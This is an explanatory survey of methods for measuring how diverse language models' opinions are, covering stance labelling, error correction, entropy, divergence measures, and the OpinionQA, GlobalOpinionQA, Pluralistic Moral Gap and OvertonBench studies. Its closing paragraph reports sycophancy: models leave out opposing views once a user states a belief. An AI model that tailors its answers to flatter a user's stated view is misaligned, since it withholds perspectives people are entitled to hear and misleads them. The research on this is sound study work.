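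Reasons can also be labelled by the moral values they appeal to. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), Sorensen and colleagues built a system that takes a description of a situation, lists the values, rights and duties that bear on it, and estimates whether each supports or opposes the action. For assisted dying, the list might include autonomy, compassion and a duty to preserve life. Such a list could serve as a codebook for reasons, but someone would still have to check which values each answer appeals to. The system was trained on values written by GPT-4, so its lists may omit values that GPT-4 tends to leave out.

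Chowdhury, Hristidis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Subjective Opinions and Justifications of LLMs and Web Search Engines*, labelled both stance and type of reason. For each of 544 questions on social, political and health topics, they collected up to 100 results each from Google and Bing. They also asked small models from OpenAI and Google ten versions of each question, five of them negated. To get a stance score, they counted support as +1, neutral as 0 and opposition as −1, reversed the signs for negated questions, and took the average.

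| Pair | Correlation of stance scores |
|---|---|
| Google and Bing | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| The two chatbots | 0.75 to 0.76 |
| A search engine and a chatbot | 0.34 to 0.47 |

Chowdhury and colleagues also sorted the reasons into epistemic (appeals to facts), practical (appeals to consequences) and moral. Web pages offered a mixture, while the chatbots relied overwhelmingly on epistemic reasons, a narrowing that stance labels alone would not show.

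However, weaknesses in the comparison probably affect the size of the difference it found between chatbots and web pages. The chatbots had to return a stance and a "brief natural explanation", whereas the web pages averaged over 500 tokens and had more room for values and emotion. Llama 3.1 8B labelled the stances of the web pages and all the reasons, and people only spot-checked the labels. The same model never scored above 0.55 on the *IssueBench* labelling task, so its labels may contain many errors.

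The average is also a poor measure of diversity. Ten neutral answers score 0, and so do five supporting and five opposing answers. Even a model that agrees with everything scores 0 if half of the ten questions are negated, because its support for the five negated questions cancels its support for the other five. This is a real risk, since OpenAI's model still mostly answered "support" after negation on over a third of the debate questions it had originally supported. Keeping the separate labels avoids the problem, and the next section explains what to compute from them.

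### Correcting for labelling errors

If people have measured how often a classifier makes each mistake, simple algebra can remove the expected effect from the results. Suppose that a share t of a model's answers opposes a claim. The classifier finds 90% of these answers, which is its sensitivity. It also labels 5% of all other answers as opposing, which is its false-positive rate. The share that it reports is

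observed = 0.90t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.05 + 0.85t

A true minority of 5% therefore appears as 9.25%. If the minority has died out, the classifier still reports 5%. Anyone who took the labels at face value would conclude that the stance had lost about half its share, when in fact it had disappeared. Solving for t gives the corrected share:

t = (observed − 0.05) / 0.85

This correction turns 9.25% back into 5%, and 5% into 0. For any classifier, the formula is (observed − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate), which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. A result clearly below zero suggests that the assumed error rates are wrong.

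With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives one equation per label. For example, the observed share of "for" is the sum, over all categories, of each category's true share times the rate at which the classifier labels answers in that category "for". Solving the equations together gives the corrected distribution.

The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty. With 400 answers, an observed share of 9.25% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and dividing by 0.85 raises this to 1.7. If the false-positive rate is estimated from 200 human-labelled answers, its uncertainty contributes about the same amount. The 95% interval for the corrected share of 5% then runs from just above 0 to almost 10%, so the data can barely distinguish a minority view that still appears from one that has disappeared. Having people label more majority answers would help most, because the corrected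 share of a small minority depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the sensitivity.

For a rare stance, people can also read every answer that the classifier assigns to it. In the example, the classifier would flag about 37 of the 400 answers, of which 18 oppose the claim. If no answers opposed the claim any more, the classifier would still flag about 20, and readers would reject them all. This check misses the two or so opposing answers that the classifier overlooked, but it gives direct evidence of whether the stance still appears.

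Error rates measured on one generation may not hold for the next. Suppose the minority stance stays at 5% of answers, but later answers are easier to classify and the false-positive rate falls from 5% to 2%. The observed share is then 6.4%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 1.6%, which looks like a large decline even though the true share has not changed. If the minority stance disappears and the false-positive rate rises to 8%, the same correction gives 3.5%, so the stance appears to survive.

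Shifts of this size are plausible. In the *IssueBench* tests, the classifier recognised 58% of neutral texts in the first set and 77% in the second, with the same model and instructions. People should therefore label a new sample from every generation, without knowing which generation each answer came from.

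## Comparing the distribution of stances with a reference population

The distribution of labelled stances is hard to interpret alone. If 90% of a model's answers support assisted dying, the model may have lost an opposing view, or its answers may reflect a public that mostly agrees. Researchers therefore compare the distribution with a reference from people or an earlier model. Entropy describes a single distribution, so this comparison needs a measure such as total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence or Wasserstein distance.

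### Entropy

Stance entropy, H = −Σ qₛ log₂ qₛ, was 1 bit for the evenly split answers about meat and 0 for the one-sided ones. Many papers divide it by its maximum, log₂ k for k stances, so that the normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1 for any number of stances.

Suppose generation 0 supports a claim in 80% of its answers and opposes it in 20%, while generation 5 does the reverse. Both have an entropy of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which stance each belongs to. Entropy can therefore show that answers have become more uniform, but not that the majority has changed sides.

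### Three distances

Let pₛ be the share of stance s in the reference distribution P, and qₛ its share in the model's distribution Q. Total variation, also used for the partisan gap on survey questions, is ½ Σ |pₛ − qₛ|. It equals the share of the model's answers that would have to change stance for Q to match P. If one distribution splits 80/20 between two stances and the other splits 20/80, total variation is 0.60.

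Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pₛ log₂(pₛ/mₛ) + ½ Σ qₛ log₂(qₛ/mₛ)

If we draw an answer from either the model or the population with equal probability, the divergence is the average information, in bits, that the answer's stance gives about its source. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no stance in common. The 80/20 and 20/80 splits have a divergence of 0.28.

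Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, applies when the options have an order, as on a scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for". It is the smallest average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If neighbouring options are one step apart, the formula is

W(P, Q) = Σ |Fₚ(i) − F_q(i)|

where F(i) is the share of answers at position i or below. Some papers divide the result by the length of the scale, so that the maximum is 1.

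### An example on a five-point scale

Suppose a survey gives the reference distribution below, and two models answer the same question:

| Position | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Against | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| For | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Strongly for | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The 10% in strong opposition is missing from both models' distributions. It has moved to the opposite end of the scale in model A and to the neighbouring option in model B.

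| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (reference: 2.25 bits) | 1.97 bits | 1.97 bits |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.057 bits | 0.057 bits |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.4 steps | 0.1 steps |

Only Wasserstein distance distinguishes between the models. Model A's cumulative shares differ from the reference by 0.10 at each of the first four positions, which adds up to 0.4, while model B's differ only at the first position. Model B therefore ranks closer to the reference. This is sensible if the aim is to measure how far opinion has shifted, because model B still opposes the claim in 30% of its answers. But model B scores well even though its users would never see strong opposition.

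The results should list the least common stances separately, with each stance's share of the reference population and the number of model answers that express it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, also recommends checking for missing and low-frequency answers alongside any overall distance between the two distributions.

The separate line is also better evidence when the sample is small. If a model matched the reference exactly, 100 of its answers would differ from the reference by an average total variation of about 0.08 by chance, so a measured 0.10 would be weak evidence of a real difference. The chance that those 100 answers would include no strong opposition is less than 1 in 30,000.

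Real survey questions have even smaller groups. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports how Americans answered a question about increasing federal spending on education. 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it should not be done. If a model matched these shares but moved the last 3.9% to "a lower priority", its Wasserstein distance from the survey answers would be only 0.039 steps.

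Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the stance-embedding experiments used, is more sensitive to stances missing from the model's answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses it for this reason to compare models with national surveys. With the reference first, the formula is Σ pₛ log₂(pₛ/qₛ), where pₛ is the share of the reference population that takes stance s and qₛ is the share of the model's answers that do. The result is infinite if no sampled answer takes a stance that some people take, which can happen by chance even when the model does express that stance. For example, a stance that the model takes 2% of the time has a 13% chance of being absent from 100 answers. Adding a small amount to every share keeps the result finite, but its size then depends on the amount added.

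Jensen–Shannon results also need a label giving the logarithm base and whether the number is the divergence or its square root, since both choices change the number reported for identical data. The divergence of 0.057 bits in the example is 0.040 with natural logarithms. Many papers report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.24 in base 2.

Wasserstein distance requires ordered labels, but stance labels are only partly ordered. "Mixed" fits between "for" and "against", but a refusal has no natural place in that order. One solution is to calculate total variation over all the labels, and Wasserstein distance over only the answers that argue for one or both sides.

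### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Two datasets from 2023 did much to establish the use of these distances for language models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 15 Pew polls of Americans, with 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer letters with the survey responses.

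They rejected total variation because it ignores the order of the options. If every person answered "a great deal", a model that always said "a fair amount" and one that always said "not at all" would both have a total variation of 1. Their alignment score uses Wasserstein distance instead:

alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and a perfect match scores 1. Refusals were left out and compared separately. Model A from the example scores 0.90 and model B scores 0.975.

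Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All of the 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differed on climate change. Training on human feedback often made the match worse. For political moderates, the score was 0.79 for OpenAI's raw davinci model and 0.71 for text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback. The later model typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option, so it matched the most common view among liberals and moderates but did not reproduce the disagreement within those groups.

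Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their GlobalOpinionQA dataset has 2,556 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which treats the options as unordered. They tested one model, from Anthropic, and its answers were closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

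On some individual questions, the model gave very little probability to answers that many people chose. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, compared with about 31% of both Americans and Russians. When the prompt asked how a Russian would answer, the distribution shifted but remained narrow. The probability of "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9%, and that of "morally acceptable" fell to 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it.

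### How the shape of the reference affects the score

A model can have a high alignment score with a group without reflecting that group's opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. The order and lettering of the options strongly affected the answers, and many models favoured whichever option had the letter A. When the researchers averaged over different orders, each option was about equally likely. On average, the models' answers were no closer to those of the American population than to a uniform distribution.

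A model whose answers are spread almost evenly across the options will be closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this also explained why models seemed closest to particular groups in earlier surveys, including those behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. They saw signs of improvement only in instruction-tuned models with more than 70 billion parameters.

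The same problem affects newer models when they state percentages. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 for distributions on World Values Survey questions and compared them with those of 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolian opinion is nearly uniform on these questions. National rankings need checking for this effect, including one, cited in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), that placed the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland closest to current models.

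A simple check is to score the uniform distribution, which represents choosing answers at random, as if it were another model. In the experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, its total variation distance from Pew respondents was 0.271, averaged over several groups. The three raw models did little or no better when answering as respondents, scoring between 0.248 and 0.274. Their assistant versions did much worse than random choice, scoring between 0.372 and 0.458.

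### Recent results

Current models also tend to give answers that are more concentrated than human opinion. Liu and colleagues measured normalised entropy on the World Values Survey for OLMo 3.1, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B. It averaged 0.77 for people and between 0.17 and 0.51 for the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. When the models stated percentages instead, their distributions were slightly flatter than human opinion, with entropy between 0.83 and 0.87. For 37% of questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model would have chosen.

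On OpinionQA, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports alignment scores of 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans for GPT-4.1. The gap grew from 0.047 to 0.073 after fine-tuning on economically left-leaning text. Both scores are below the 0.77 to 0.79 that the raw davinci model reached with each ideological group in 2023, so a newer model is not necessarily closer to the public.

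Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, ran four open models on 28,763 combinations of country and question from GlobalOpinionQA. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance, so lower is better:

| Model | Prompt names the country | Prompt also asks for several viewpoints | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
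| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Asking the models to consider several viewpoints did not help, and it increased the distance for three of them. Demographic Pluralism, the researchers' own method, divides a country into demographic groups, generates several viewpoints within each group, and averages the resulting answer distributions. Part of its advantage may come from the temperature of 0.1 at which Wu and colleagues read the probabilities. This setting greatly exaggerates a model's preference for its leading answer, and averaging many such distributions spreads the answers out again.

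Jo fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the human answer distributions in OpinionQA, which reduced the average Wasserstein distance on held-out questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the best single temperature for the original model reduced it to 0.17. Even the fine-tuned model's distance is more than three times the distance that results from dropping the smallest group in the education example, so a model could look well matched and still lack that group's answer.

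### The Pluralistic Moral Gap

Those datasets mostly contain political and social questions with fixed options. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studies everyday moral dilemmas and compares reasons as well as verdicts.

The dilemmas came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. To make it harder for models to recall the original threads, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from the forum. The final set has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgment has a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and a written reason.

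Russo and colleagues asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it. They measured the absolute difference between the shares of human and model verdicts that were "acceptable", which equals the total variation distance when there are only two options. The average gap was between 0.23 and 0.34 for individual models and 0.22 for a panel that drew each verdict from a randomly chosen model. Assigning the models an age and gender did not improve on the best model's result.

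The gap between the models and people was small on dilemmas where at least 90% of people gave the same verdict. Where people were almost evenly divided, it rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

Some increase in the gap is inevitable as people become more divided, because sampling error grows. Two random groups of 32 people would differ by about 0.10 on average if the population were evenly divided, compared with 0.04 if 95% agreed. A model that always gave the majority verdict would have a gap of 0.05 at 95% agreement and 0.45 at 55%. The observed gaps are too large to be sampling error, but smaller than a model with only one answer per dilemma would produce. This suggests that the models express some disagreement, but much less than people do.

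To compare the reasons, Russo and colleagues extracted the values in them with Value Kaleidoscope and grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. People and models favoured similar values, with nine of the top ten in common, but the models relied on theirs far more:

| Value | Share of model mentions | Share of human mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
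| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Each side's own top ten | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Russo and colleagues also calculated the normalised entropy of the values mentioned for each dilemma. It averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people, and the difference was larger for dilemmas that divided people. This gap looks smaller than the one in the table, probably because a single dilemma involves only some of the 60 values, even for people. The pooled figures also reflect the models' repetition of the same values across dilemmas.

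The researchers then gave the models sets of values to reason from, sampled according to how often people mentioned each value on similar topics. The average gap in verdicts fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and entropy rose to 0.52. But the sampled values came from reasons in the same dataset, so the test does not show that the method would work as well on another community's dilemmas.

The study has several other limits:

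- All the human judgments come from one forum, whose users chose to take part and can read one another's verdicts before replying. They are not a random sample of any population.
- People judged the original posts, while the models judged shorter retellings that may have omitted details that mattered.
- The 60 values rest on automatic extraction and clustering. The initial clusters overlapped heavily, with a separation score of 0.09 out of a possible 1, although five annotators then revised them.
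- The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer current.

These limits make the exact figures uncertain, especially for the general population, but the difference between 81.6% and 35.2% is large. Comparing verdicts alone would not show it.

### Choosing the reference

The same model can look narrow or representative depending on the reference population. A national survey is the best source for comparing a model with the public, because pollsters choose respondents to represent a population and weight the results. The World Values Survey is particularly useful for moral questions. As *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) explains, it has over 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries and regions and repeats most questions over time.

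Survey percentages are estimates. If 10% of 1,000 respondents hold a view, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points, and for the same percentage in a subgroup of 100 it is about 6. Survey results can also be out of date. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with opinions that Pew collected in 2019. Survey respondents choose from fixed options, while an audit of free text has to convert each answer into an option, which adds labelling errors only to the model results.

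National averages can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, with 80% of one and 20% of the other supporting a policy. A model that swaps these figures matches the overall 50/50 split exactly, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.60. Such errors matter if the model adapts its answers to the user.

Forums supply reasons in people's own words, which surveys rarely do, and they cover personal dilemmas that no pollster asks about. But nobody knows which population the users represent, so a forum is better for finding out which reasons exist than for estimating how common they are.

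For a model trained on its own outputs, the most direct reference is generation 0, the model before that training. Every generation can answer the same questions in the same format, so differences in format or wording between people and models do not affect the comparison. But generation 0 may already be narrow, in which case a small distance from it does not show that a later generation is diverse. Suppose 60% of the public supports assisted dying, compared with 96% of answers from generation 0 and 98% from generation 5. The total variation distance between the two generations is only 0.02, but the distance from the public has grown from 0.36 to 0.38.

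Fully trained assistants are especially likely to start with a narrow range of stances. Jang and colleagues asked OLMo 2, at successive stages of training, to produce answers in set proportions, such as 70% to 30%. The average total variation distance from the target was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. When a survey exists, an audit should therefore report both distances, using generation 0 to measure change and the survey to show how much disagreement the outputs contained at the start.

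A distance from generation 0 also doesn't show whether stances became more or less varied. It rises if a stance disappears, but it rises just as much if a model that always supported a claim begins to oppose it in some answers. Entropy can distinguish these cases, but it doesn't show which side gained.

### Whether a model should match a population

The argument for matching a model's stances to a population's is that these systems answer millions of people and can influence what they believe. Durmus and colleagues warn that a model that favours certain opinions could promote one dominant worldview and make people's beliefs more alike. Russo and colleagues add that people are most likely to want advice on dilemmas without an obvious answer, where hearing different views is particularly helpful. A model that always gives the majority verdict leaves out the other views.

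*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that a population may be misinformed, in which case a model should not imitate it. Santurkar and colleagues make a similar point about racist views. They also note that no single distribution can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, so choosing a population is a political decision.

Even when the distribution of stances across a model's answers matches the population's exactly, each reader may see only one side. *Express Your Doubts* therefore favors answers that present the relevant positions together. Measuring this requires counting the viewpoints in each answer, regardless of how common each one is, rather than comparing frequencies.

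Much of this dispute is about what developers should aim for, which a measurement does not have to settle. Wu and Bodhwani separate the descriptive question of how closely a model fits a population from the normative question of how it should act. A system that forecasts public opinion should reproduce the real proportions, while one that supports public debate might give neglected arguments more space. The distance from a survey is useful to know in both cases, but developers should minimize it only for the forecasting system.

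Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe for this reason, and warn against optimising for it as a benchmark without regard to the application. Optimising for human answer distributions can also have side effects. When Jo trained the small Llama model to match answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it matched them better on new questions but lost much of its creative ability on other tasks.

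## Measuring how many human viewpoints an answer covers

A stance label marks a two-sided answer as "mixed" whether the answer contains two viewpoints or ten. To tell such answers apart, researchers count how many viewpoints each one contains from a reference set, which is a list of viewpoints that people hold on the question.

### Coverage and validity

Coverage is the share of the reference set that appears in the answer. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the share of the answer's viewpoints that belong to the reference set:

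coverage = reference viewpoints in the answer / all viewpoints in the reference set

validity = reference viewpoints in the answer / all viewpoints in the answer

These two measures are called recall and precision in search-engine research. Suppose interviews about assisted dying produce five viewpoints. Two are in favor, based on choice and relief from pain, and three are against, based on pressure on the sick, religious belief and the duties of doctors.

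| Answer | Viewpoints it contains | Of these, in the reference set | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Long | 12 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The long answer has higher coverage, although seven of its viewpoints match none from the interviews. An extra sentence can add a match but rarely removes one, so coverage alone rewards length and unsupported views. Validity penalises unmatched viewpoints, but some may be sensible ones that no interviewee mentioned, so someone should read them before treating them as errors. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend merging paraphrases, because otherwise an answer that makes one point three times seems to contain three viewpoints.

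Rewarding a model for covering more viewpoints can encourage longer answers, as Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) found in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They trained small models with a reward for covering a list of viewpoints and a smaller reward for keeping the viewpoints distinct. When they removed the second reward from a 3-billion-parameter model, its answers kept getting longer, but coverage did not improve. On questions with five reference viewpoints, the model scored 53.9 on a separate entailment test, compared with 54.6 for the version with both rewards. Its uniqueness score was also lower, at 91.4 compared with 97.7.

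The results also depend on the rule for matching viewpoints. Fu and colleagues matched viewpoints by embedding and found that one sentence could match several reference viewpoints because of shared words. They then accepted a pair only if each text was the other's best match, and used each text only once. In a test where success meant matching every paraphrased viewpoint to its original, this rule raised the success rate from 73% to 91%. The test did not measure whether the program could separate opposing viewpoints with similar wording.

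Coverage can also describe a set of answers. If each answer contains two of six viewpoints, coverage per answer is 0.33, but coverage for the whole set can range from 0.33, if every answer contains the same two, to 1, if the answers together contain all six. Both figures are therefore worth reporting.

### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, collected viewpoints from people and had the same people judge whether an answer represented their views. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are political and come from Model Slant, an earlier study of perceived bias. The other 45, such as "Is piracy theft?", come from PRISM and concern values and everyday life.

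They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant received three questions and did the following for each one:

1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

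The first participants had no earlier statements to vote on, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues supplied some from a pilot study or, for the PRISM questions, from a language model. They collected 28,992 ratings in total.

An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online deliberation tool, then grouped participants who had voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and an answer covers it if the group's mean rating is at least 4. An answer's coverage is the share of viewpoints it covers, and a model's score is its average coverage over all questions.

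Participants' votes on whether to tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights produced six viewpoints. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them: that stricter laws would reduce violence, which about 61% of participants believed, and a mixed position that accepts regulation but affirms gun rights, which about 5% held. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of participants raises the score to about 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six.

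Weighting can also lower a score. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, but only 7% of participants held those four, so its coverage was 0.50 unweighted and 0.07 weighted. The unweighted score is better for detecting when an answer omits minority viewpoints, while the weighted score measures the share of people whose view appears in the answer.

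### Votes instead of embeddings

Votes group people by what they accept, regardless of how anyone phrases it. Suppose three people vote on statements about meat:

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat is wrong. | agree | agree | disagree |
| Eating meat is fine. | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Slaughter causes needless pain. | agree | agree | disagree |

An embedding model might place "Eating meat is wrong" and "Eating meat is fine" close together because they share most of their words. Measured by votes, they are as far apart as possible, since everyone who accepts one rejects the other. "Slaughter causes needless pain" shares no words with "Eating meat is wrong" but has the same pattern of votes. If we calculate distance from the votes alone, counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as −1, the distance between Ana and Ben is 0, and Carla is √12, or about 3.5,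 from both.

Participants in OvertonBench approved 85% of the statements by other members of their group and disapproved of 6%. For statements by outsiders, they approved 49% and disapproved of 38%. This comparison is partly circular, because the algorithm formed the groups from these votes. The groups also overlapped, with an average separation score of 0.38, where 1 means completely distinct. Votes can only show disagreements that the statements raise, so two people who oppose eating meat for different reasons will look alike if no statement mentions those reasons.

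A more serious weakness is that the groups are small. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm divided them into an average of 7.1 groups on the PRISM questions and 9.6 on the political ones. For a question on gay conversion therapy, it found 13 viewpoints. The best answer covered five, and the other eight together represented 13% of participants, or about one person per viewpoint. In such cases, one person's rating decides whether a viewpoint counts as covered. Sixty people are also too few to include every minority view, because a view held by 2% of the population has a 30% chance of being absent from the sample.

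### Scores on OvertonBench

The models' scores ran from 0.350 to 0.417, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues report as 0.35 to 0.41. The table compares the best and worst models with two reference points. The models' figures are statistically adjusted for question difficulty.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, the best model | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Average of eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
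| Gemma 3 27B, the worst model | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Covering one viewpoint per question (the largest, if weighted) | 0.169 | 0.524 |
| Counting a viewpoint if any of the eight models covered it | 0.687 | 0.768 |

Even combined, the eight answers left out almost a third of the viewpoints. The models are no longer current, but the result suggests that using several models recovers only part of what each one omits.

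Seven of the eight models had a lower weighted score than a hypothetical model that represented only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this is because ratings vary more in large groups, so fewer of these groups reach the threshold. The scoring rule may also contribute, because their definition requires a majority of the people with a viewpoint to feel represented, but their calculation uses the mean rating. A group with ratings of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 has a majority who feel mostly represented, but its mean is 3.6, so the viewpoint counts as missing. When the researchers lowered the threshold in steps to 3.6, the same three models still ranked highest, but the rest of the ranking changed noticeably.

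The ranking depends even more on the questions. DeepSeek V3 had the highest score on the PRISM questions (0.492) and the lowest on the political ones (0.219). o4-mini had the highest score on the political questions (0.358) and the second lowest on the PRISM ones (0.395). An overall score partly depends on the mix of topics, so an audit of moral questions needs results from questions of that kind.

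Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with the political slant that other Americans had perceived in the same models. Over the 15 political questions, the models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41). Such a trade-off is plausible, because a bland centrist answer can seem fair to both parties without representing anyone's actual position. But the evidence for it is weak, since the comparison included only seven models and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50. The result is still a reason to measure neutrality and coverage separately.

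### Replacing the raters with a language model

Hiring over a thousand people for every new model is impractical, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested automatic raters on the political questions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that person's ratings of seven answers, and asked it to predict the rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from averaging the person's seven other ratings.

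They nevertheless report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' human and automatic scores. In each test, they replaced the human ratings of only one of the eight models with automatic ones, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. If all eight models are ranked by their automatic scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which moves from seventh place to first. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. An automatic rater like this might help find answers that people should review, but its ranking of models is not reliable enough to replace human ratings.

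The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. OvertonBench ratings measure how well a whole answer represents one person's perspective. If an answer on assisted dying gives equal space to choice, pain, pressure on the sick and religious belief, a religious opponent might rate it 3 because three quarters of it concerns other people's views. If the other groups do the same, no viewpoint reaches 4 and coverage is 0.

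Fu and colleagues objected that this wording often favours answers that take one side, so they changed it. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. With this instruction, each group in the example could receive a 4, which would give the same answer a coverage of 1.

The two kinds of score are therefore not comparable. With the changed wording, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.394 when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 0.424 after Fu and colleagues trained it to provide them. Seven of the eight much larger models scored below 0.424 with human raters, before any adjustment for question difficulty, but this does not show that the small model represents more people than they do. Fu and colleagues call their version an adjusted setting rather than a replacement for the benchmark. They did not publish scores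 with both wordings for the same answers, so it is unknown how much the wording changes the scores of real answers.

Their prompt also leaves out the participant's ratings of other answers. In the pilot study for OvertonBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 0.94 points when it was given only the written view, and 0.64 when it was also given the ratings. So the changed judge may be less accurate as well as more lenient.

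Checking whether a viewpoint is present is closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, but asking people whether they feel represented is better for detecting an answer that mentions the religious objection only to dismiss it. An audit could use both measures on the same answers. If coverage is high on the first and low on the second, the answers include the viewpoints, but the people who hold them don't feel represented.

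### Viewpoints from online discussions

Existing discussions are a cheaper source of viewpoints. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) introduced the PluralEval method and WildSCOPE, a dataset with about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts.

PluralEval first splits each comment into atomic opinions, each of which makes a single claim. For example, "Your sister had no right to an invitation, but you should have told her sooner" contains two. It then groups opinions that make the same point and summarises each group as one viewpoint. Next, it asks the model under test the question and requests a set number of opinions, such as ten, in a single reply. A language model judges whether the reply entails each viewpoint, which gives both coverage and validity.

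The judge accepts too many matches. Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of its decisions, half of them accepted matches and half rejected ones, and they agreed with 80. In most of the 20 disagreements, the judge had accepted an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. This suggests that between a fifth and two fifths of the accepted matches were wrong. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models still hold because the judge is lenient with all of them. But that is true only if the error rate is the same for every model, and a model that writes longer replies with more material on the topic gives a lenient judge more chances to find a false match.

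The study's main finding is that coverage falls when the user states a belief, because the models leave out views that oppose it. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. An audit that uses only neutral prompts could therefore overestimate the range of viewpoints seen by users who state their beliefs, so it would be worth repeating some questions with a stated belief on each side.

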